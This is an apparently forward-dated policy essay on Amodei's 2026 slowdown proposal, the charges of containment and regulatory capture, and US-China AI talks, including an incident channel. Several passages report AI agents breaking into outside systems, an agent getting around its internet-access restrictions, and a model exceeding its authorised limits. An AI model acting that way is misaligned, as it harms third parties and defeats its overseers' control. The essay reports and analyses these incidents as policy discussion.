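In the same essay, Amodei asked the United States to hold China back. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wanted the US to refuse to sell China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling, and stop companies in authoritarian countries from distilling American models without permission. He urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", which is almost what Jake Sullivan said in 2022.

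| Proposal | Who would have to change their plans |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside each company | Frontier companies, starting with Anthropic |
| Agreed limits among companies in democracies | Mostly American companies |
| Agreement with China | Developers in both countries |
| Tighter chip controls | Chinese developers, and sellers such as Nvidia |
| Action against distillation | Chinese developers |

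Anthropic would share the burden of the evaluators and the agreed limits. The chip controls would do it little or no harm, and a crackdown on distillation would protect its business.

### Why he joined the two

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese projects would run the risks American companies were carefully avoiding. Even if China escaped those risks, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. On this reasoning, a bigger lead gives the leader more time for safety.

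He had argued for the controls before he called for a slowdown. In a July statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, he said that China makes too few chips to build more powerful models than the United States unless it gets American hardware. Distillation lets China get around part of that shortage and come within a few months of the frontier.

Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two of work on safety could greatly reduce the risk. But the American lead is only about seven months, so using all of it to slow down would give less than a year. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. Unless China also agrees to slow down, Amodei needs something like the controls to get even one extra year.

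So Amodei had a real safety reason for measures that Beijing calls containment. But someone who cared only about the US lead would have asked for the same measures, and Amodei was open about wanting to keep that lead. He promised that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

If China accepted limits that others could verify, the two aims would no longer call for the same policy, since the United States would not need export controls to buy time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes its third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei wants to keep the controls because he fears Chinese military power as well as accidents. But the United States would answer the charge of containment better by offering to relax the controls in return for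 verified limits than by stating its good intentions. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues offers roughly that trade by letting China buy finished chips for monitored facilities.

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the argument weak. He asks what a lead consists of, since one country may have the best model while the other has more robots and factories. He also sees a contradiction in fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who presented these as alternative outcomes, both bad. Bauschard argues more persuasively that an overwhelming American lead might tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan or American AI companies while it thought it still could.

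### Support from competitors

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the essay within about two days. Musk wrote, "Dario is right," and Altman promised that OpenAI would also let evaluators in.

The New Indian Express points out that none of them named a rate of progress he would accept. It also says that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company called Trump to stop a proposed industry self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the three leading laboratories. If that is right, Musk went from opposing that body to praising a slowdown in about a month, and the praise committed him to nothing. Altman's promise means more because evaluators may find things that OpenAI would prefer to keep quiet.

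Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and their competitors will struggle to catch up. A limit that kept every company in its present place would therefore benefit Amodei and Altman most. It would benefit Musk much less, so his support is slight evidence against the view that the proposal is a plot by the leaders, though he expressed that support in only three words.

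### Beijing's reply

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. According to KPBS, an American public broadcaster, the *Global Times* called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", full of provisions for containing China. The newspaper also accused Washington of trying to shut China out of global AI governance. That accusation is wrong about Amodei, who wrote that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China".

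A few days later, a longer Global Times article, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), argued that the calls were a form of regulatory capture and cited the economist George Stigler. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said that the front-runners wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could absorb the cost of testing and audits, while later entrants would struggle to do so.

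Liu's argument is sound but limited. In a hypothetical example where evaluators and audits cost every company $40 million a year, a company with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a challenger with $200 million would spend 20%. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but a challenger would then face the full cost just as it reached the frontier.

However, the companies that struggled with safety rules would mostly be American. An American law would not put evaluators inside DeepSeek, and if it made American models more expensive or delayed their release, DeepSeek would gain customers. The *Global Times* says Chinese models already account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American ones. Stigler's theory explains how Anthropic might use safety rules against American start-ups, but not how those rules would contain China. The argument for containment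 has to rest on the chip controls and the action against distillation, where it is strong because Amodei said openly that he wanted China to stay behind.

Chinese critics also objected to Amodei's assumptions. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher quoted in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), said that Americans always expect other countries to treat them as they would treat others. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, makes a more practical objection, that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it authoritarian and a grave danger. The letter cites research in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat, though the research did not cover political leaders. Amodei may have chosen the language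 for Washington, where a proposal that sounded soft on China would have had little chance.

### Washington's reply

The call had little chance in Washington. Trump called the pressure for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted AI laboratories held accountable for what they made, but he too put staying ahead of China first.

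Amodei opposed a moratorium and wanted to slow down by no more than the American lead, so Johnson was rejecting something Amodei had not proposed. A better objection would have been that nobody can measure the lead accurately enough. If officials believed it was seven months and slowed down by six, but the real lead was four, China would end up two months ahead. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

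ChinaTalk suggests that the effect on the American lead depends on how companies slow down. Limits on computing power, or on the use of AI to automate research, would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. If companies instead tested finished models for longer before release, Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from, and the true gap might hardly change. But companies could keep building more powerful models internally, so delaying releases would not address Amodei's worry about recursive self-improvement.

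Trump said the essay would help China and the *Global Times* said it would contain China, but they were worried about different parts of it. China would gain if American companies slowed down and the chip controls leaked, while the United States would gain if the controls tightened and the slowdown never came. Beijing's worry is better founded for now, because the controls are already law and the slowdown depends mostly on promises.

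David Sacks, who made the charge of capture from the American side, also argued that the threat of lawsuits already gives Anthropic and OpenAI reason to be careful. That argument is weak for a danger on this scale. OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders who never agreed to use them. A lawsuit also comes only after the damage, which could exceed what a company can pay.

Sacks made a stronger argument when he questioned the evaluators' independence, noting that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors work for the government. Anthropic would contract its own evaluators and keep a "narrow" power to redact what they write. Having a public agency choose and pay the evaluators would remove most of this objection.

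The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in March is weaker evidence against the capture theory than it appears. The New Indian Express cites it because companies do not usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. But Amodei was asking Congress for rules, and the Pentagon would not necessarily administer them. The blacklisting shows that Anthropic had enemies in the administration, but the company may still have wanted rules that favoured it.

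### Contracts and a share sale

The *Global Times* argued that Anthropic was not behaving like a company that believed in slowing down. It listed deals for computing power worth $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale, payments of about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX, and more than $100 billion promised to Amazon over ten years. It attributed the figures only to media reports.

Even if the reports of these deals are all correct, the deals don't contradict the essay, because companies would keep training models under its proposal. Anthropic also needs computing power to serve its customers and do safety research. The contracts do show that it expected to keep growing. A company with bills of this size can hardly afford to stop alone while competitors take its customers, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a limit that binds everyone.

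Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The *Global Times*, citing Reuters, says the company hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion, and that Amodei's essay appeared a day after the plan became public. Zhang suggested that talk of a slowdown could make weaker growth look like responsible leadership. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), an American critic of the technology industry, notes that Anthropic was already winning the race and had reported two profitable quarters in a row. He doubts that the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

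The date is weaker evidence than Zhang implies. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, so an essay prompted by that attack would have appeared at about the same time anyway. Warning that technology like Anthropic's may soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage is also an unlikely way to sell shares, though it does advertise how powerful the technology is. Anthropic's position in the race matters more than the timing, because the leading company gains the most from any rule that preserves the current ranking.

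OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, days before Altman endorsed the slowdown. OpenAI had trained the model long before, so releasing it is weak evidence of how fast he meant to go afterwards, though he did not delay the release.

### Delays that cost something

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that reproduces his post, says the company would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend). Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

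Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. He also estimated that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than the essay, since a company that cared only about its position would not willingly give up so much of it just before selling shares.

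Outsiders had only Anthropic's word for the reason, though. Large projects often run late, and a company with a late project has reason to call the delay a safety measure. Better security would also protect Anthropic's most valuable property from competitors. The embedded evaluators had started work by then and could say whether the model had been ready to train in November. If they confirmed that it had, the delay would be much stronger evidence.

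OpenAI also held back, but after accidents. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August, following the attack on Hugging Face, and stopped more in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. These decisions delayed OpenAI and probably cost it money. But any company whose software had just broken into someone else's computers would have had legal reasons to stop, whatever it thought about the long-term danger. The pauses are good evidence that the danger was real and that a leading developer can stop when it wants to. They are much weaker evidence that Altman would accept a limit in a year without such accidents.

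Incidents had prompted OpenAI's pauses, but Amodei said that none had caused Anthropic's delay. He had admitted in September, though, that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

The follow-up essay also describes a rule that is hard to explain as regulatory capture. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using that model for research on future ones, except for safety work. Anthropic adopted this wait on its own, and Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. If the law used Anthropic's definition, only a company that had advanced the frontier would have to wait, while companies behind it could use their new models at once. That would burden the leader, which is the opposite of what Stigler's theory predicts. The risk assessments and audits that Amodei also proposed could still favour large companies,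 and so could the law's final wording, which their lobbyists would try to influence.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who would enforce the slowdown. Start-ups that build on the big companies' models gain from fast progress and low prices, so he had a stake in the matter. But he was right that a regulator with the power to delay models could use it against companies that had offended the government. Anthropic had reason to know this, because it had lost control of access to two of its own models for nearly three weeks in June.

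### Shared dangers, separate remedies

On 14 September, the day Guo criticised the essay, a Chinese standards body published a framework that named some of the same dangers as the essay. The body could hardly have written it in the two days since Amodei's essay appeared, so Chinese experts had evidently reached these concerns on their own. This weakens the idea that AI safety is an American invention for holding China back.

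Agreeing about the dangers did not bring the two governments closer to a joint slowdown. A framework for Chinese developers leaves China free to choose its own pace, while a joint limit would also determine how far ahead the United States stays. Each government also sees the other's lead as a danger, and slowing the other country down as part of the remedy. KPBS reports that Chinese leaders have warned of foreign entities with advanced AI, and Amodei and Bessent both called a Chinese lead a grave danger.

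The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter. In one version, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper, the model shows that this danger ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its chip supply is cut. Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing accident data with Beijing.

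Simpler arithmetic gives the controls some effect, but it also shows how they could fail. Suppose that a follower races whenever

chance of winning × value of winning > added risk of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe.

In an example with invented numbers, the follower has a 40% chance of winning a prize worth 10, and racing adds a 5% risk of a catastrophe in which it would lose 60. Its expected gain of 4 exceeds its expected loss of 3, so it races. Chip controls that cut its chance of winning to 25% reduce the expected gain to 2.5, and it stops. But if the controls, and talk like Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins", also convince it that the prize is worth 20, the expected gain rises to 5 and it races again. Evidence from accidents that doubled its estimate of the risk would raise the expected loss to 6, and it would stop.

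Verification is another obstacle. Amodei cites SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles, as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. He conceded that companies might find ways around limits on what goes into training.

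His lowest level of agreement, a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, avoids much of this trouble because neither country would have to give up any of its position in the race. For the same reason, each government would learn very little about the other's motives from seeing it sign.

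## Official AI talks between the United States and China, 2024–2026

The American and Chinese governments have not yet agreed on even a ban of that kind. Since 2024 they have discussed AI in Geneva and at four meetings between their presidents, without signing a treaty on it. Most of what the public knows about the results comes from readouts, the summaries each government publishes of its meetings. Both governments probably made a promise if it appears in both readouts, but if only one government reports it, that government may be claiming more than it got.

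### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans said beforehand that their technology policies, including the chip controls, were not up for negotiation. In their readouts of the meeting, the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Neither readout listed any commitments, and the two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

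Biden and Xi did make one promise, agreeing in Lima in November 2024 that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* mentions the agreement, and both governments included it in their readouts of the meeting. Neither country can check whether the other is keeping it, because nuclear command systems are among their most closely guarded secrets. A president could also keep formal control while relying on software for missile warnings that leave him a few minutes to respond.

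The United States gave up nothing by promising to keep a person in charge of nuclear launches, which had been its declared policy since 2022. China probably gave up little too, because no leader gains by letting a machine start a nuclear war. But American officials had been asking China to make the commitment, so they learned something when it agreed.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 led to an agreement to hold talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced it during the visit, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed it on 19 May. Neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned competition over technology, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

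The two governments described the purpose of the dialogue differently. Bessent wanted a "protocol" that would, above all, keep non-state actors from obtaining powerful models. The Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two countries needed to promote AI's development as well as improve its governance (People's Daily, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Both aims are legitimate, but each government chose one that would require more of the other. Bessent's aim, if he pursued it seriously, would heavily affect the open-weight models that Chinese companies release. Guo's would raise the question of the chips that the United States refuses to sell.

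Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If so, one would expect American negotiators to have proposed a limit that would slow China down, but there is no sign that they did.

### Washington, September 2026

On 20 September, four days before their presidents met, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng agreed on the outline of a formal dialogue that would include an "incident line" for AI accidents. In *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, Bessent says he then wanted both sides to agree on the leading dangers, and suggested uncontrollable agents and hackers who work for no government.

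The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November and a separate channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the Chinese readout contained the same two promises and added that the countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Officials may find it hard to choose between the incident channel and the military one, since an attack by runaway AI agents could look just like one by a foreign army's hackers.

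The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Chinese accounts of their next meeting still called it artificial intelligence. The difference would matter if the governments negotiated a limit. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so a limit on it would cover ordinary chatbots. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues use "superintelligence" for machines much smarter than people, so a limit using their definition might not cover any existing system.

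Each government can test whether the incident channel works, but it will have more trouble telling whether the other is using it honestly. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. A government that kept quiet about an accident could therefore say afterwards that it had not thought it serious. The public statements also leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

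### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be useful, and some models might be delayed if Chinese testers learned a better way to detect a dangerous ability. But he did not say that either government would have to act on a test result.

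Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own readout when Bloomberg reported on the talks in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

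The next day, Bessent announced a more specific understanding, that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the same interview. In one, people would be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover a drone choosing a target. In the other, no "major military operation" could start without a human, so a general who had ordered an attack could leave the choice of targets to software. Human involvement is also a weaker standard than human control, which was the standard set for nuclear weapons in Lima. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

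On 20 November, Trump said that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them, or how they would apply them. The day before, he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed every form of globalist regulation. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because a deal between two countries is not global regulation.

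The leaders also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen and issued a declaration with four points, none about AI. Sputnik's *Trump, Putin, Xi Discussed International Situation, Strategic Stability* (2026) gives the text, in which they repeated that a nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They could have added the Lima promise to commit Russia to it. Russia inherited a Soviet system that could reportedly order a nuclear counterattack with very little human involvement, so the promise might have meant more from Putin than from Biden or Xi.

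The two governments do not seem to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue. The Korea Times had expected the presidents' meeting to count as the next exchange, and perhaps it did. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They have agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, but have not published an AI agenda for Miami.

### What the promises limit

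| Meeting | Promise on AI | Can the other side check it? | Does it limit development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | None published | Nothing to check | No |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Only for automated launch systems |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue between governments | Yes | No |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | It can test the line, but not whether the other reports honestly | No |
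| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions, by Bessent's account | No | Perhaps for some autonomous weapons |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", by Trump's account | Unknown | Unknown |

These promises place almost no limits on AI development, and the exceptions concern military uses of AI. An army that took the Shenzhen understanding seriously, for example, might cancel a weapon designed to fight a whole campaign by itself. None of the promises stops a company from training a more capable model or requires it to wait. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue also involves no commitment to slow down.

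This also means neither government can plausibly accuse the other of using the talks to hold it back. Trump's guardrails might change that if they include limits. Negotiators would then have to argue about where to set the limits and when they should take effect.

### Talking and staying ahead

American officials have been open about wanting to stay ahead. According to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, Trump arrived for the September summit's AI discussions wanting to "leave it exactly where it is", and he had called warnings of an AI catastrophe a "hoax". Two days after meeting Xi, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more, well above Epoch's estimate of seven months. Amodei would use part of such a lead to work on safety, but Trump wanted to keep all of it. "When you're leading, you don't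 open it up to each other," he said, which is hard to reconcile with Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods.

Bessent has been more consistent. In September he said that AI laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to", leaving the decision to them. In November he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said hackers were already using. He also said, correctly, that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. That helps explain why the two governments could agree on it so easily.

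The understanding came in the same week as the new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, which Bessent's own department had helped write. Trump said after the summit that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. A government can sincerely want to avoid accidents and still restrict a rival's access to chips, but the timing gave Chinese officials little reason to expect that safety talks would improve theirs.

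Beijing did not offer to slow down either. Guo had dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as fearmongering, and Xi said at the White House in September that both countries had a responsibility to develop AI as well as manage it. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in response to the chip rules, and its suspended ban on selling gallium and other minerals to the United States was due to take effect again later in November unless Beijing extended the suspension.

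Trump's remark that the technology may be "too super" is the main sign of a change. He made it after a series of domestic technology outages led him to replace his cyber director. If the outages worried him, he may really want limits on AI. But he was also reporting on a trip that had produced few results, and announcing future guardrails was an easy way to add another.

### Warnings without trust

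Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks talks can be worthwhile even though neither country intends to slow down. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own AI safer because that protects its own citizens, whatever the other government does. Officials would share information about new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen or escaping human control. A binding agreement would be welcome, but the approach doesn't depend on one.

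Some of this information could also help a rival build better AI. Sheehan suggests weighing that risk against the gain in safety. He argues that if a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans should want even an adversary to use it. He also thinks China has lessons to offer, since its domestic rules have not dramatically slowed innovation.

The incident channel shows how this could work between governments that do not trust each other. Suppose agents from an American laboratory break into Chinese power companies without being told to. If Washington says nothing, there is a 30% chance that Beijing mistakes the break-in for a deliberate attack and retaliates, doing 40 units of harm to the United States. A warning would reduce the chance to 10%, but the embarrassment and exposed secrets would do 5 units of harm. The expected harm is 12 units for silence and 9 for a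 warning, so even a selfish government would send one. If retaliation would do only 10 units of harm, however, the expected harm would be 3 units for silence and 6 for a warning, and the same government would keep quiet. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the channel would be most reliable in the worst emergencies and would carry little news of the smaller accidents that come before them.

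The government that receives a warning has a harder task than the one that sends it, because a deliberate attacker would also claim that its attack was an accident. The receiver would want to see the laboratory's records, which the sender might refuse to hand over. It also has to answer the call. During several crises, Washington and Moscow used the hotline they had set up in 1963, while they continued to build missiles. But after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

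Sheehan says that American officials would not have to take Chinese promises on faith, because a long conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. But such a conversation reveals competence more than intentions. The scientists at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, understood the dangers of anthrax very well. Sheehan admits that understanding a risk doesn't guarantee action, and recommends combining what officials learn with an analysis of the other side's interests.

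He also opposes trading safety measures for looser chip controls, because a government that treats safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly. That is a good argument about research and testing, which depend on effort, but a weaker one about limits that inspectors can check, such as the number of chips in a building. The Montreal Protocol's payments to developing countries to give up CFCs worked whether or not those countries cared about the ozone layer. But chips may now be a weaker incentive, since Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s.

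A sceptic can explain all these meetings more simply, because a government that only wanted to win the race would also agree to talk. Talking requires it to give up almost nothing, looks responsible, and may reveal what the rival is doing. By the standard of costly signals, agreeing to the channel is very weak evidence of good faith. Sheehan could accept this, because his approach does not depend on good faith. If he is right about self-interest, a government responsible for an accident will usually send a warning when the danger is great. The sceptic would expect it to wait until journalists or the victims had found out.

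### A first step with a price

The easiest convincing step would be for either government to use the channel to report its own country's AI accidents. The White House could tell Beijing about the next serious accident involving an American model before the public learns of it, with enough technical detail for Chinese companies to protect themselves. To do this reliably, it would first have to make American laboratories report accidents promptly to the government, which some of them would dislike. China could do the same for its own models. This would be convincing because a government that cared only about appearances would rather not admit a failure to its main rival.

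Delaying a model would be a greater sacrifice. The two governments could agree on one test, such as whether a model can copy itself to other computers against instructions, and each could promise to block the release of any model that failed. Washington would then have to stop a company like OpenAI from earning money on a finished product, and Beijing would have to keep a popular open-weight model from users abroad. The promise would be more credible if each government let the other's experts watch the test.

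Stopping a training run would come closest to a real limit. Suppose each government ordered a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips to shut down for 30 days while inspectors from the other country confirmed that it was idle. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, each shutdown would cost $144 million. Both governments could afford that, and a government with other large data centres could keep training there, so the shutdown would prove little unless the idle data centre held a large share of the country's chips. But the inspectors would learn how to count and monitor the other country's chips before either government had to depend on the result.
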